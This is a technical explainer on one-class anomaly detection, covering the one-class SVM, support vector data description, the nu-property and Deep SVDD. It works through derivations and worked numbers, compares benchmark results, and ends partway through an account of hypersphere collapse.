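Under the Gaussian kernel, k(x, x) = 1, so every input is mapped to a point at distance 1 from the origin in feature space. Kernel values are always positive, so the angle between any two mapped points is below 90° and the distance between them is below √2. So all inputs, however far apart they were originally, lie on one patch of a sphere of radius 1.

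### The one-class SVM

An ordinary support vector machine separates two labelled classes with the plane that leaves the widest gap on either side. *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution* (Schölkopf, Platt and colleagues, 2001) extended this method to unlabelled data by separating the data from the origin of the feature space. The origin can serve as the second class because, under a Gaussian kernel, an input far from every training example has a feature-space dot product near zero with all of them.

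A plane consists of the points z with ⟨w, z⟩ = ρ, where the vector w is perpendicular to the plane and ρ/‖w‖ is the plane's distance from the origin. With n training examples x₁, …, xₙ, the method solves

minimise ½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/(νn)) Σ ξᵢ
subject to ⟨w, φ(xᵢ)⟩ ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.

This is the primal problem, stated in terms of the plane itself. The first two terms push the plane away from the origin and towards the data. The slack variable ξᵢ is 0 for an example on the far side of the plane, and equals the shortfall for an example that falls short. Without slack, a single faulty recording in the training set could pull the plane back towards the origin. The parameter ν, between 0 and 1, controls how heavily slack is penalized, with a smaller ν giving a heavier penalty.

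The primal problem contains φ(xᵢ), which may have infinitely many entries. The standard way round this attaches a multiplier αᵢ ≥ 0 to each example's condition and a multiplier βᵢ ≥ 0 to each ξᵢ ≥ 0. Setting the derivatives with respect to w, ρ and ξᵢ to zero then gives

w = Σ αᵢφ(xᵢ),  Σ αᵢ = 1,  αᵢ = 1/(νn) − βᵢ ≤ 1/(νn).

Substituting these back leaves the dual problem:

minimise ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)
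subject to 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ 1/(νn) and Σ αᵢ = 1.

The dual problem depends on the training examples only through the kernel. Its solution gives the examples weights that sum to 1, with a cap on each weight, so that the weighted examples resemble one another as little as possible. Most of the weight therefore goes to examples at the edge of the data. The examples with positive weight are the support vectors, and they lie on the plane or on its wrong side. Examples strictly on the correct side get no weight, and removing them from the training set while keeping the cap the same would not change the boundary.

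The anomaly score of a new input x is

s(x) = ρ − Σ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x),

and the detector flags x if the score is positive. A support vector with a weight strictly between zero and the cap lies exactly on the plane, so its own weighted similarity gives ρ.

For a training set of two numbers, 0 and 1, with γ = 1 and ν = 0.5, each number gets weight ½ by symmetry, and the threshold is ρ = ½(1 + 0.368) = 0.684. The detector accepts a new value of 0.5, which has weighted similarity 0.779, and flags a new value of 2, which has 0.193. The accepted region is the interval from 0 to 1.

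If ν = 1, the cap is 1/n and every example must get exactly that weight. The score is then ρ minus the average similarity to the whole training set. It ranks inputs in the same order as a kernel density estimate, which places a small Gaussian bump on each example and adds the bumps up.

### Support vector data description

Tax and Duin (2001) described the difficulty of one-class training as a boundary with support from one side only, since no examples press on it from outside. Something else has to keep it tight. In SVDD, which Tax and Duin (2004), in *Support Vector Data Description*, set out in full, the size of the sphere does this. With centre c and radius R, the primal problem is

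minimise R² + (1/(νn)) Σ ξᵢ
subject to ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.

The slack ξᵢ measures how far example i lies outside the sphere, in squared distance. Tax and Duin weighted the slack by a constant C, which corresponds to 1/(νn).

The review by Ruff and colleagues derives the R² term in the SVDD objective by assuming that anomalies are uniformly distributed over a bounded space. Let d be an input's distance from the sphere's centre. Suppose each normal input outside the sphere adds a loss of d² − R², and each anomaly inside it adds a loss of ν(R² − d²). The average loss over anomalies is then at most νR² times the share of the space that the sphere fills, and so at most νR². Replacing the unknown anomaly loss with this bound and dividing the objective by ν gives the SVDD objective. The bound is very loose when the sphere fills a tiny share of the space, so the derivation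 doesn't justify the exact trade-off between the sphere's size and the losses on normal inputs.

As written, the problem is not convex because R² appears in the conditions, so a local minimum need not be the best one. Replacing R² by a new variable r ≥ 0 makes it convex. Chang, Lee and Lin, in *A Revisit to Support Vector Data Description*, rederived the dual on this sounder basis. It is

maximise Σᵢ αᵢ k(xᵢ, xᵢ) − Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)
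subject to 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ 1/(νn) and Σ αᵢ = 1,

and the centre is c = Σ αᵢφ(xᵢ), a weighted average of the training examples. The support vectors again have positive weight and lie on the sphere or outside it. The score is the squared distance from the centre,

‖φ(x) − c‖² = k(x, x) − 2 Σ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x) + Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ),

and the detector flags x if this exceeds R².

Raising R² by one unit reduces the penalty term by at most 1/(νn) per example, or 1/ν in total. If ν = 1, this reduction is at most one, so enlarging the sphere never lowers the objective. *Towards Convexity in Anomaly Detection* (2024), which builds on this reformulation, gives a solution with the centre at the mean of the data and a radius of zero. The examples stay spread out, so distance from the mean still ranks new inputs. A zero radius ruins a detector only when the feature map has also mapped the inputs to the same point.

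### When the plane and the sphere agree

Under the Gaussian kernel every k(xᵢ, xᵢ) equals 1, and the weights sum to 1, so the first term of the SVDD dual is always 1. Maximising 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) is the same as minimising the double sum, which is what the one-class SVM does. The two methods therefore find the same weights. Their scores also match, since

‖φ(x) − c‖² − R² = 2(ρ − Σ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x)).

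In the example with training values 0 and 1, the SVDD sphere has R² = 0.316.

| New value | One-class SVM score | SVDD squared distance minus R² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.095 | −0.190 |
| 2 | 0.491 | 0.982 |

In feature space, all inputs lie on the surface of a sphere of radius 1. A plane cuts a cap off that surface, and so does a second sphere that intersects it. The same argument works for any kernel that gives every input the same similarity to itself.

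With other kernels, the methods can produce very different boundaries. If the kernel is the plain dot product and normal readings run from 4 to 6, the one-class SVM with a very small ν accepts everything above 4, including a reading of 50, while SVDD accepts only readings between 4 and 6.

### The ν-property

The parameter ν has a second meaning, which makes it easier to choose than a price of slack. At the best solution,

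- the share of training examples strictly outside the boundary is at most ν, and
- the share on the boundary or outside it is at least ν.

Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, prove this for a sphere with a fixed centre. Let dᵢ be the squared distance of example i from the centre and let r = R². The objective becomes

J(r) = r + (1/(νn)) Σ max(0, dᵢ − r).

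Suppose m examples lie strictly outside the sphere. If r grows slightly, the first term of J grows by the same amount and each outside example's contribution falls by 1/(νn) times that amount, so J changes at the rate 1 − m/(νn). If m were greater than νn, a slightly larger sphere would have a lower J, so the best sphere has m ≤ νn.

If m′ examples lie on or outside the boundary, shrinking r slightly increases the penalty for each of them, and J changes at the rate m′/(νn) − 1. This rate is negative when m′ < νn, so a smaller sphere would be better. The best sphere therefore has m′ ≥ νn. (A sphere with r = 0 cannot shrink, but then every example is on or outside the boundary, so m′ = n ≥ νn.) Dividing both results by n gives the property.

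Suppose five examples have squared distances 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 from a fixed centre, and ν = 0.3, so that νn = 1.5.

| Squared radius r | Penalty | J(r) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110/1.5 = 73.3 | 73.3 |
| 3 | (1 + 97)/1.5 = 65.3 | 68.3 |
| 4 | 96/1.5 = 64 | 68 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 |

Between 4 and 100, only one example is outside, and J rises at the rate 1 − 1/1.5 = 1/3. Between 3 and 4, two examples are outside, and J falls at the rate 1/3. The best squared radius is therefore 4. One example in five lies outside, which is less than 30%, and two in five lie on or outside the boundary, which is more than 30%. Moving the farthest example from 100 to 1,000 would increase the penalty but not change the best radius, because the rate at which J changes depends only on how many examples are outside.

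The best radius is not always unique. With ν = 0.4, νn is exactly 2, so J is flat between 3 and 4 and every squared radius in that range is equally good. *Theoretical analysis for solution of support vector data description* (2011) gives the exact conditions for such ties and a way to compute a radius when they occur.

When the centre can move too, the property follows from the dual weights, which sum to 1 and are each at most 1/(νn). Every example strictly outside the boundary has the maximum weight, so at most νn examples can lie there. At least νn examples must have positive weight for the sum to reach 1, and all of these lie on or outside the boundary. The same argument applies to the plane.

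The cap also limits how much one faulty clip can shift the centre. With 1,000 clips and ν = 0.05, no clip has a weight above 2%. With ν = 0.001, the cap rises to 100%, and the method has to enclose every clip, including any faulty ones. An engineer who suspects 1% contamination should therefore set ν above 0.01 and accept that some healthy clips will fall outside the boundary.

This property applies only to the training examples. The share of new normal data outside the boundary approaches ν as the training set grows, but with a small training set the boundary can fit those examples too closely and cause more false alarms on new data. In *Support Vector Data Description for Radar Target Detection*, Pinsolle, Rouzoumka and colleagues (2026) train SVDD on 5,000 simulated radar signals without targets. Instead of relying on this property, they ignore the radius and set the threshold so that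 1% of a separate batch of target-free signals exceed it.

### What the boundary converges to

The ν-property determines how many examples lie outside the boundary, but not which region the boundary encloses. Vert and Vert (2006) proved in *Consistency and Convergence Rates of One-Class SVMs and Related Algorithms* that the region learned by a one-class SVM with a Gaussian kernel approaches the target region, a density level set, as the number of examples grows. The equivalence above extends this result to SVDD.

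They write the method as a search for a function f that minimises

(1/n) Σ max(0, 1 − f(xᵢ)) + κ‖f‖²,

where the constant κ plays the part of ν and the norm ‖f‖ penalises functions that are large or vary abruptly. In their analysis κ stays fixed while the kernel gets narrower. As it narrows, ‖f‖² approaches the plain integral of f², which places no restriction on how f varies from point to point. The best value a of the function at each point x can then be chosen separately, by minimising

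p(x)·max(0, 1 − a) + κa²,

where p is the density of the data. For a below 1 the slope is −p(x) + 2κa, which is zero at a = p(x)/(2κ). Where p(x) is greater than 2κ, the best value is 1. The limit of the function is therefore the density divided by 2κ, cut off at 1.

For a standard Gaussian and 2κ = 0.1, the limiting function equals 1 between about −1.66 and 1.66, where the density is above 0.1. It falls to 0.58 at ±1.96 and 0.04 at ±3. Accepting the points where it is at least 0.58 gives the interval from −1.96 to 1.96, which holds 95% of the data. Any threshold between 0 and 1 also gives a correct level set. The theorem assumes data with a bounded range, so strictly the Gaussian must be truncated, say at ±10.

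The kernel must not narrow too fast, or the neighbourhood of each point will contain too few examples. This makes the guarantee weak in high dimensions. For data in d dimensions with a moderately smooth density, Vert and Vert prove a bound on the method's excess error that shrinks roughly like n^(−2/(4+3d)). Halving the bound takes about 11 times as many examples in one dimension, 32 times as many in two and 130,000 times as many in ten. The method can do better than this upper bound on particular data, but the theorem gives no practical assurance for an image with thousands of pixels.

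The level set in the theorem is defined in the original coordinates. The Gaussian kernel places the plane in an infinite-dimensional space, but with unlimited data the accepted region is the same as the one obtained by estimating the density of the raw inputs and thresholding it.

### The smallest sphere is the wrong guide to the kernel

The dual and the ν-property hold for every γ, so neither helps to choose it. Choosing the γ that gives the smallest sphere doesn't work either, even though SVDD minimizes the sphere's size. Two training examples are enough to show why.

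Let the examples lie a distance d apart. By symmetry the centre is halfway between them in the feature space, so the squared radius is a quarter of their squared distance there:

R² = ¼(2 − 2exp(−γd²)) = (1 − exp(−γd²))/2.

This is 0.316 at γd² = 1 and 0.005 at γd² = 0.01. It keeps falling as γ falls and reaches zero at γ = 0, where the kernel gives every pair of inputs a similarity of 1 and the feature map sends every input, anomalies included, to the same point.

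The next table uses training values 0 and 1 and an anomaly at 10.

| γ | Squared radius | Squared distance of the anomaly from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.316 | 1.684 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 1.182 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00005 | 0.018 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Detection still works at a very small γ, because the feature space is then a shrunken copy of the original and the anomaly remains proportionally far outside the sphere. Detection fails only at γ = 0, which is also the value that gives the smallest sphere.

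When normal data form separate groups, lowering γ causes errors sooner. Suppose a fan's two speeds give readings of 0 and 10. With γ = 1, a reading of 5 has almost no similarity to either, and the detector flags it. With γ = 0.01, the sphere is smaller (R² = 0.316 instead of 0.5), but the detector accepts 5, which the fan never produces. A γ that is too large causes the opposite error. With training values 0 and 1 and γ = 10, the detector flags 0.5 and accepts almost nothing except the two training values.

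Perera and colleagues name two properties that features for one-class classification should have: compactness (similar features for examples of the same class) and descriptiveness (different features for different classes). The size of the sphere measures only compactness. A kernel density estimate must integrate to 1, which gives it a safeguard that SVDD lacks. If its bumps are too wide, they put probability where there are no data and leave less for new normal examples. We can therefore choose the bandwidth by the likelihood of normal examples held out of training.

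Users of SVDD choose γ by rules of thumb or with labelled data. Pinsolle and colleagues set it to the inverse of the variance of the training data. In their 2018 experiments, Ruff and colleagues tried ten values from 2⁻¹⁰ to 2⁻¹ and kept the one that performed best on a random tenth of the test set. That tenth included anomalies, so the choice used information that is not available in a real one-class problem.

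### Cost, raw images and hand-chosen features

Solving the dual without approximation requires the similarity of every pair of training examples, so the computation grows at least with the square of their number. The 5,000 training images of one CIFAR-10 class give 25 million similarities. A million images would give a trillion, which would take about 8 terabytes at 8 bytes each. Scoring also takes a lot of computation, because the detector has to store its support vectors and compare each new input with all of them. By the ν-property there are at least νn support vectors, which is 500 for 5,000 images and ν = 0.1.

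These drawbacks matter little for small problems. Pinsolle and colleagues applied kernel SVDD to radar signals represented as vectors of 16 complex numbers. On simulated data with Gaussian clutter (unwanted echoes) and thermal noise, it detected more targets than a standard adaptive detector at the same 1% false-alarm setting. With less regular clutter, it did worse than the standard detector on weak signals and better only on stronger ones.

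Raw images are harder. Ruff and colleagues ran kernel SVDD with a Gaussian kernel on MNIST and CIFAR-10 under the one-vs-rest protocol. They first compressed the images with principal component analysis, keeping the directions of greatest variation that together account for 95% of the variance. On MNIST the AUC ranged from 77.1% for the digit 5 to 99.5% for the digit 1 and averaged 91.3%. On CIFAR-10 the average was 64.8%. The AUC for birds was 50.0%, no better than guessing, and even the best class, trucks, reached only 75.9%. These figures benefit from tuning γ on labelled test images.

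Ruff and colleagues looked at the pictures rated most normal by a kernel density estimate, which scored almost the same as SVDD on CIFAR-10. Truck pictures mostly had a horizontal split between street and sky, and pictures of deer and frogs had similar overall colours. These pictures suggest that SVDD had also picked up layout and colour, which pixel distance captures. Birds appear against many backgrounds, and pixel distance doesn't capture what they have in common.

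Changing γ cannot fix this. The Gaussian kernel depends only on the distance between two inputs, and γ only sets how quickly similarity falls with that distance, so the order of an image's neighbours stays the same. If a dog image is closer to a cat image than a second cat image is, the dog image is also more similar for every γ above zero.

The remedy is a better description of the image, and for years people designed the features for it by hand, such as counts of edges in different directions. An expert who knows that worn bearings whine can measure the high frequencies and give SVDD those numbers, but this works only for the faults the expert thought of. Many methods that learn features automatically do not solve this problem, as Perera and colleagues point out, because they learn by telling several classes apart, and one-class training data contain only one.

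## Deep SVDD trains the features and the sphere together

*Deep One-Class Classification* (Ruff et al., 2018) introduced Deep SVDD, which learns its features from normal examples alone. It keeps the sphere of SVDD but replaces the kernel's feature map with a neural network. Kernel SVDD fits the smallest sphere around fixed representations, while Deep SVDD also adjusts the network's weights so that the representations fit in a smaller sphere.

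### The two objectives

Let φ(x; W) be the network's output for an input x, where W stands for all the weights. The soft-boundary version solves

minimise over W and R:  R² + (1/(νn)) Σᵢ max(0, ‖φ(xᵢ; W) − c‖² − R²) + (λ/2) Σₗ ‖Wˡ‖².

The first two terms are the SVDD objective for n training examples, with radius R and centre c, and with each example's slack written out. The parameter ν again limits the share of examples outside the sphere. The last term is weight decay, where ‖Wˡ‖² is the sum of the squared weights in layer l. Its constant λ was only 10⁻⁶ in the original experiments, so the term does little more than discourage very large weights.

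The one-class version has no radius:

minimise over W:  (1/n) Σᵢ ‖φ(xᵢ; W) − c‖² + (λ/2) Σₗ ‖Wˡ‖².

This is the soft-boundary objective with R = 0 and ν = 1. The 2020 review by Ruff and colleagues describes it as clustering with a single cluster and says it converges faster than the soft-boundary version. Both versions keep the centre c fixed, because a movable centre would make collapse easy.

### Training step by step

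The training procedure has six steps.

1. Train an autoencoder on the normal examples. An autoencoder is a pair of networks: an encoder compresses each input into a short list of numbers, and a decoder tries to rebuild the input from that list.
2. Discard the decoder and keep the encoder. Its weights are the starting point for W.
3. Pass training examples through the encoder once, and set c to the average of the outputs.
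4. Adjust W by gradient descent, using a small batch of examples at a time, for many epochs (passes through the training set).
5. In the soft-boundary version only, recompute R from the current distances every few epochs. Ruff and colleagues did so every five.
6. Score a new input by its squared distance from the centre, s(x) = ‖φ(x; W*) − c‖², where W* are the final weights.

The fifth step alternates between updating W and R because they usually differ in scale, and a step size that suits one may not suit the other. With W fixed, R is the only unknown, and a line search finds it by comparing the objective at different values of R. By the argument behind the ν-property, the best R² is the squared distance that leaves a fraction of about ν of the training points outside the sphere.

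Between these updates, only weight decay and the examples outside the sphere affect the weights, because examples inside it have zero loss. If ν = 0.1, about a tenth of the examples are outside just after an update, and each counts ten times as much as it would in a plain average. Gradient descent pulls them inwards, and the next update reduces the radius. The one-class version pulls every example towards the centre at every step, and pulls the farthest ones hardest. A faulty clip hidden in the training data can therefore strongly influence the one-class version.

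Ruff and colleagues tried other centres and obtained similar results, but training was faster and more reliable when c lay close to the network's first outputs. They removed the bias terms from every layer as further protection against collapse.

The finished detector consists of the weights, the centre and, in the soft-boundary version, the radius. Unlike a kernel method, it stores no training examples, and the computation per epoch grows only linearly with the size of the training set.

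### Finding what normal examples share

Ruff and colleagues argue that a network can map varied normal inputs close to one point only by extracting the features they share. Anomalies lack these features, so the network should map them farther from that point.

Suppose each recording of a fan gives two numbers, its loudness relative to the average and the pitch of its hum. Three healthy recordings have the values (−1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 1), so only the loudness varies. A network with one layer and no activation function outputs w₁ × loudness + w₂ × pitch. If the starting weights are 0.5 and 0.8, the three outputs are 0.3, 0.8 and 1.3, and the centre is their average, 0.8. Ignoring weight decay, the one-class loss is (0.25 + 0 + 0.25)/3 ≈ 0.17. Gradient descent reduces w₁ to zero and leaves w₂ at 0.8. The output is then 0.8 for all three recordings, and the loss is zero.

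| Recording | Score before training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy, (1, 1) | 0.25 | 0 |
| Wrong pitch, (0, 3) | 2.56 | 2.56 |
| Far too loud, (5, 1) | 6.25 | 0 |

The network now responds only to pitch, which the healthy fans share, so the fan with the wrong pitch stands out more clearly than before. But because loudness varied among the healthy fans, the network ignores it and gives a perfect score to a fan whose loudness is five times outside the usual range. The objective rewards compactness, one of the two properties that Perera and colleagues ask of one-class features, but not the other, descriptiveness. Any ability to distinguish anomalies therefore has to come from the network's design, its starting weights or luck about which features the normal data share.

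Before 2018, most deep anomaly detectors relied on autoencoders and flagged inputs that the decoder reconstructed badly. Ruff and colleagues argued that the designer of an autoencoder has to guess how much to compress the data. The network can copy any input if there is no compression, and can only output an average if there is too much. Deep SVDD instead makes the compactness of the representation part of the training objective.

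### The 2018 experiments

Ruff and colleagues tested Deep SVDD under the one-vs-rest protocol, with ten tasks on MNIST and ten on CIFAR-10. Each MNIST task had about 6,000 training images, each CIFAR-10 task had about 5,000, and every task had 10,000 test images. They used small convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image to detect local patterns. The MNIST network had two convolutional layers and 32 outputs, and the CIFAR-10 network had three convolutional layers and 128 outputs. Ruff and colleagues trained each deep model from ten random starting points and averaged the AUCs.

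A third experiment used photographs of stop signs from a German traffic-sign collection. The anomalies were adversarial examples, photographs that an algorithm had altered slightly to make a classifier misread them. The table gives the mean AUC in each experiment, averaged over the ten classes for MNIST and CIFAR-10.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Stop signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SVDD | 91.3% | 64.8% | 67.5% |
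| Kernel density estimate | 86.9% | 64.9% | 60.5% |
| Isolation forest | 92.3% | 55.5% | 73.8% |
| Autoencoder | 89.7% | 59.4% | 79.1% |
| AnoGAN | 91.3% | 61.8% | no result |
| Soft-boundary Deep SVDD | 93.5% | 63.3% | 77.8% |
| One-class Deep SVDD | 94.8% | 64.8% | 80.3% |

An isolation forest scores an input by how quickly random splits of the data separate it from the rest. AnoGAN uses a network that generates images like the normal ones, and scores an input by how closely that network can reproduce it.

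On MNIST, one-class Deep SVDD had AUCs from 88.5% for the digit 5 to 99.7% for the digit 1, and it was best or tied for best on nine of the ten digits. On CIFAR-10, its AUCs ranged from 50.8% for birds to 75.9% for ships, and it was best on only four of the ten classes. The kernel density estimate did best on deer, frogs and trucks, the classes with a typical overall layout or colour. Ruff and colleagues suggested that the local filters of a convolutional network may be a poor choice for such classes.

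The tie with kernel methods on CIFAR-10 matters because the reason for using a network was to learn better features. Kernel SVDD used some labelled test images to choose γ, but the kernel density estimate used none and did equally well. Three layers trained on 5,000 images of one class had not learned much that distinguishes birds from other animals and vehicles.

The soft-boundary version scored slightly lower than the one-class version in all three experiments. Ruff and colleagues suggested this might be because the training data contained no anomalies, so leaving some examples outside the sphere had no benefit.

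The stop-sign result is weak evidence for Deep SVDD. The test set had 270 normal images and only 20 adversarial ones, which gives 5,400 pairs of one normal and one adversarial image. Deep SVDD's 1.2-point lead over the autoencoder amounts to about 65 of these pairs, so ranking a single adversarial image above 65 more normal images would produce the lead. Results also varied by about 3 points between random initializations.

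Deep SVDD is now a standard baseline, and researchers still apply it in new fields. Belov, Kolotkov and colleagues (2026), in *Time-domain anomalies in solar and stellar flares*, trained the soft-boundary version on simulated brightness curves of ordinary flares, with 64 outputs and ν = 0.1. This setting leaves about a tenth of the normal curves outside the sphere, so being outside it is not enough to call a flare anomalous. The team therefore fitted a curve to the distances of normal flares beyond the boundary and used it to judge how unusual a new distance was. They classed 36% of the flares in a catalogue from the Kepler space telescope as weak anomalies and 30% as strong ones. The team suggests that many flares depart from the standard physical model, though a network trained only on simulations may also react to any difference between simulated and real data.

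### The shape of the learned region

A sphere is an appropriate boundary only if the normal representations are spread equally in all directions from the centre. The Deep SVDD objective does not require this, because it sums squared distances regardless of direction. Suppose normal outputs have a standard deviation of 1 along one axis and 0.1 along another. A point one unit from the centre on the narrow axis is ten standard deviations out, but it gets the same score as an ordinary point one unit away on the wide axis.

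*Deep Orthogonal Hypersphere Compression for Anomaly Detection* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) deals with this by adding a projection layer after the network. For each batch, the layer finds the directions along which the outputs vary and rescales the outputs along each one, so that the new coordinates are uncorrelated and equally spread. In the example, this divides the wide axis by 1 and the narrow axis by 0.1. The ordinary point's squared distance stays at 1, and the unusual point's becomes 100.

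### The soap-bubble objection

Zhang and colleagues also argue that a ball is the wrong region even when the spread is equal. Their argument starts from the thin shell in which nearly all points of a high-dimensional Gaussian lie, which they compare to a soap bubble. They state that a point from a standard Gaussian in d dimensions lies at least

√(d − 2√(dt))

from the centre with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−t). With d = 100 and t = 4.6, at least 99% of points are more than 7.5 units away. An input whose representation falls exactly on the centre is then unlike any normal example, but Deep SVDD gives it the lowest possible anomaly score.

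In one simulation, normal points came from a 16-dimensional Gaussian and one group of anomalies came from a much tighter Gaussian nearby. Normal points lie about 4 units from the centre on average and the anomalies only about 2.6, so a score based on that distance rates most of these anomalies as more normal than the normal data.

The outputs of a trained network need not be Gaussian. Zhang and colleagues handle this by assuming that some function can turn the outputs into a standard Gaussian without stretching any distance by more than a factor η. The guaranteed distance from the centre is then the Gaussian one divided by η, apart from a small correction for where the centre lies. However, Deep SVDD trains the outputs to approach the centre. If it brings half of them within 0.01, η must be so large that the guaranteed distance is also below 0.01, and the theorem no longer implies an empty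 centre. The shell also disappears if the outputs vary along only one or two directions. Whether a particular network has a hollow centre therefore has to be measured. Zhang and colleagues found anomalies close to the centre in one of their detectors, trained on a collection of graphs (networks of linked points) called COX2.

They add that a ball in many dimensions is mostly empty. A thousand points in a ball of radius 5 have a density of 12.7 per unit of volume in two dimensions, 0.06 in five and less than 0.0001 in ten. But this trend depends on the unit of length. With a radius of 0.5, the density rises from about 1,300 in two dimensions to about 400,000 in ten. The concern about gaps does not depend on units, though. *Restricted Generative Projection for One-Class Classification and Anomaly Detection* (2023) likewise reports large empty regions inside the spheres that Deep SVDD learns,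 and proposes a method that spreads the representations more fully through the region.

### A shell between two spheres

The remedy of Zhang and colleagues is to accept only the region between two spheres with the same centre. They first train the single-sphere method with the projection layer for a while and measure each training example's distance dᵢ from the centre. They set the inner radius r_min so that a small share of the examples lies inside it, and the outer radius r_max so that the same share lies beyond it. They then hold both radii fixed and minimise the average of

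max(dᵢ, r_max) − min(dᵢ, r_min),

plus weight decay. The loss has the same lowest value, r_max − r_min, anywhere in the shell, and it rises as a point moves beyond the outer sphere or into the inner one. The anomaly score is

s = (d − r_max)(d − r_min).

With radii of 8 and 12, a point at distance d from the centre scores (d − 10)² − 4, which is −4 at distance 10, 5 at distance 13 and 96 at the centre. The score therefore ranks inputs by how far d is from 10, the middle of the shell, much as the typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues does for a Gaussian. The two-sphere loss penalises mapping every input to the centre, but it doesn't rule out collapse by itself, because mapping every input to one point inside the shell gives the lowest possible loss.

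Zhang and colleagues measure the benefit of the hole by how much more densely the normal data fill the smaller region. In k dimensions the density rises by the factor

1 / (1 − (r_min/r_max)ᵏ).

If the inner radius is 90% of the outer one, the factor is about 1.5 in ten dimensions but only 1.005 in fifty. A factor of 2.5 in fifty dimensions requires an inner radius that is 99% of the outer one. So, as with the 100-dimensional Gaussian, the hole removes little volume unless the shell is very thin.

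The one-vs-rest results below are mean AUCs over ten classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | 64.8% | 87.4% |
| Single sphere with projection layer | 76.6% | 90.6% |
| Two spheres with projection layer | 77.7% | 91.9% |

Most of the improvement comes with the projection layer, and the second sphere adds about one point. The CIFAR-10 figures for Deep SVDD come from the 2018 paper, so differences in training may account for part of the improvement. On Fashion-MNIST, where Zhang and colleagues gave Deep SVDD the same network as their own methods, the improvement is smaller.

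The second sphere made a larger difference on some graph data, raising the AUC from 51.8% to 73.5% on one class of the ER_MD dataset. However, the results are sensitive to the radii. On MUTAG, a set of 188 graphs, the AUC of the two-sphere method was 67.7% when 10% of the training examples set each radius and 90.9% when 1% did. A user with only normal data would have no direct way to tell which setting is better.

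*ResAD++* (2025), a detector for industrial images, and *Learning Discriminative and Generalizable Anomaly Detector for Dynamic Graph with Limited Supervision* (2026) later reused the two spheres, and both cite the soap-bubble effect. They also train on some known anomalies, so their results do not show how well the shell works with normal data alone.

### Several centres

Normal data often form several groups, such as recordings of a fan with two speeds. Deep SVDD with one centre has to pull these groups together, and may discard the features that distinguish them. A detector that ignores speed may miss a fan stuck between its two speeds. Multi-centre versions give each group its own sphere and usually score an input by its distance from the nearest centre.

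Zahra Ghafoori and Christopher Leckie proposed such a version, deep multi-sphere SVDD, in 2020. Its objective replaces R² with the average of the squared radii and penalises each example only for lying outside the sphere with the nearest centre. Hu, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *One-class Text Classification with Multi-modal Deep Support Vector Data Description*, use a softer assignment that counts every sphere but gives closer ones more weight. They start from an autoencoder, as Ruff and colleagues did, and place the centres with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. With unequal weights the ν-property no longer holds in general, so ν can no longer be read as a limit on the share of examples outside.

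Hu and colleagues tested one, three, five and ten spheres on thirteen news-text tasks. Going from one sphere to ten raised the mean AUC of the one-class version only from 86.1% to 86.3%. They suggest that some topics have a simple distribution and that more centres make training harder, especially with little data. A network can also merge groups that a fixed feature map would keep apart, which reduces the benefit of extra spheres.

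If the normal examples have class labels, these can determine the centres. *Multi-Class Deep SVDD* (2023) assigns one centre to each known class of astronomical object. *Interpretable Multi-Hypersphere Deep Anomaly Detection for Open-set Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) also trains each sphere to enclose its own class and exclude the other normal classes. On five CIFAR-10 tasks with two normal classes, its mean AUC was 90.3%, against 69.8% for deep multi-sphere SVDD and 52.1% for Deep SVDD. The comparison favours methods that use labels, because the AUC measures how well each normal class ranks against the rest. The published settings also list only one random seed.

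Yang and colleagues also found that smaller spheres can make detection worse. They generated two-dimensional data with four normal classes and an arc-shaped group of anomalies near one of them, then trained a linear network and a deeper one. The deeper network reduced the average radius from 0.64 to 0.29 and assigned 97% of the normal points to the right class. But it also moved the anomalies towards the normal spheres, and its AUC for detecting them fell to 57.8%.

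## How the network collapses every input to one point

Deep SVDD trains a network to map normal data into the smallest possible sphere around a centre c. A network that outputs c for every input shrinks that sphere to a radius of zero. The part of the loss that depends on the data is then zero, the lowest value it can take. Anomalies are also at distance zero from c, so all inputs get the same score and the AUC is 50%.

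Ruff and colleagues named this outcome hypersphere collapse. The loss contains only the distances of normal examples from the centre, with no term that pushes other inputs farther away, so it cannot prevent collapse. Kernel SVDD with a fixed kernel avoids the problem because its feature map does not change, but choosing the kernel's width by the size of the sphere reintroduces it. *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) still puts collapse first among the weaknesses of Deep SVDD.

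### A network with one weight

Suppose a network multiplies its input by a single weight w. Healthy machines give readings of 1, 2 and 3, and the centre is 1. The loss is

L(w) = ⅓[(w − 1)² + (2w − 1)² + (3w − 1)²].

The slope of the loss is zero when 14w = 6, so the best weight is 3/7. The three outputs are then 3/7, 6/7 and 9/7, and the loss is 1/7, or 0.143. A faulty machine with a reading of −5 gives an output of −15/7 and a score of (22/7)² = 9.88. No healthy reading scores above 0.33, so the detector catches the fault easily.

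Adding a bias makes the output wx + b. With w = 0 and b = 1, the output is 1 for every input and the training loss falls to 0. The reading −5 also scores 0, as would a reading of 1,000, so this network cannot detect anomalies even though its training loss is lower than the first network's.

### Three ways to produce a constant

Ruff and colleagues prove three propositions about how a deep network can map every input to the same point. The simplest case is a network without bias terms whose weights are all zero. Each layer multiplies its inputs by zero, so every input produces the same output, c₀. In a ReLU network, c₀ is the origin. If the centre c equals c₀, all distances to the centre are zero, the radius can be zero, and the weight-decay term is zero. Both versions of the objective contain only nonnegative terms, so no other weights can give a lower value.

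The same solution is available if training can move the centre, because it can move c to c₀.

The second proposition is that a bias term makes collapse possible for a fixed centre c too. If a hidden layer has a bias and its weights are all zero, its output is σ(b), the activation function applied to the bias, whatever the input. The later layers then also return a constant, and suitable values for the bias and the later weights make this constant equal to c. For example, a ReLU unit with zero weights and a bias of 4 outputs 4, and a weight of c/4 in the next layer turns this into c.

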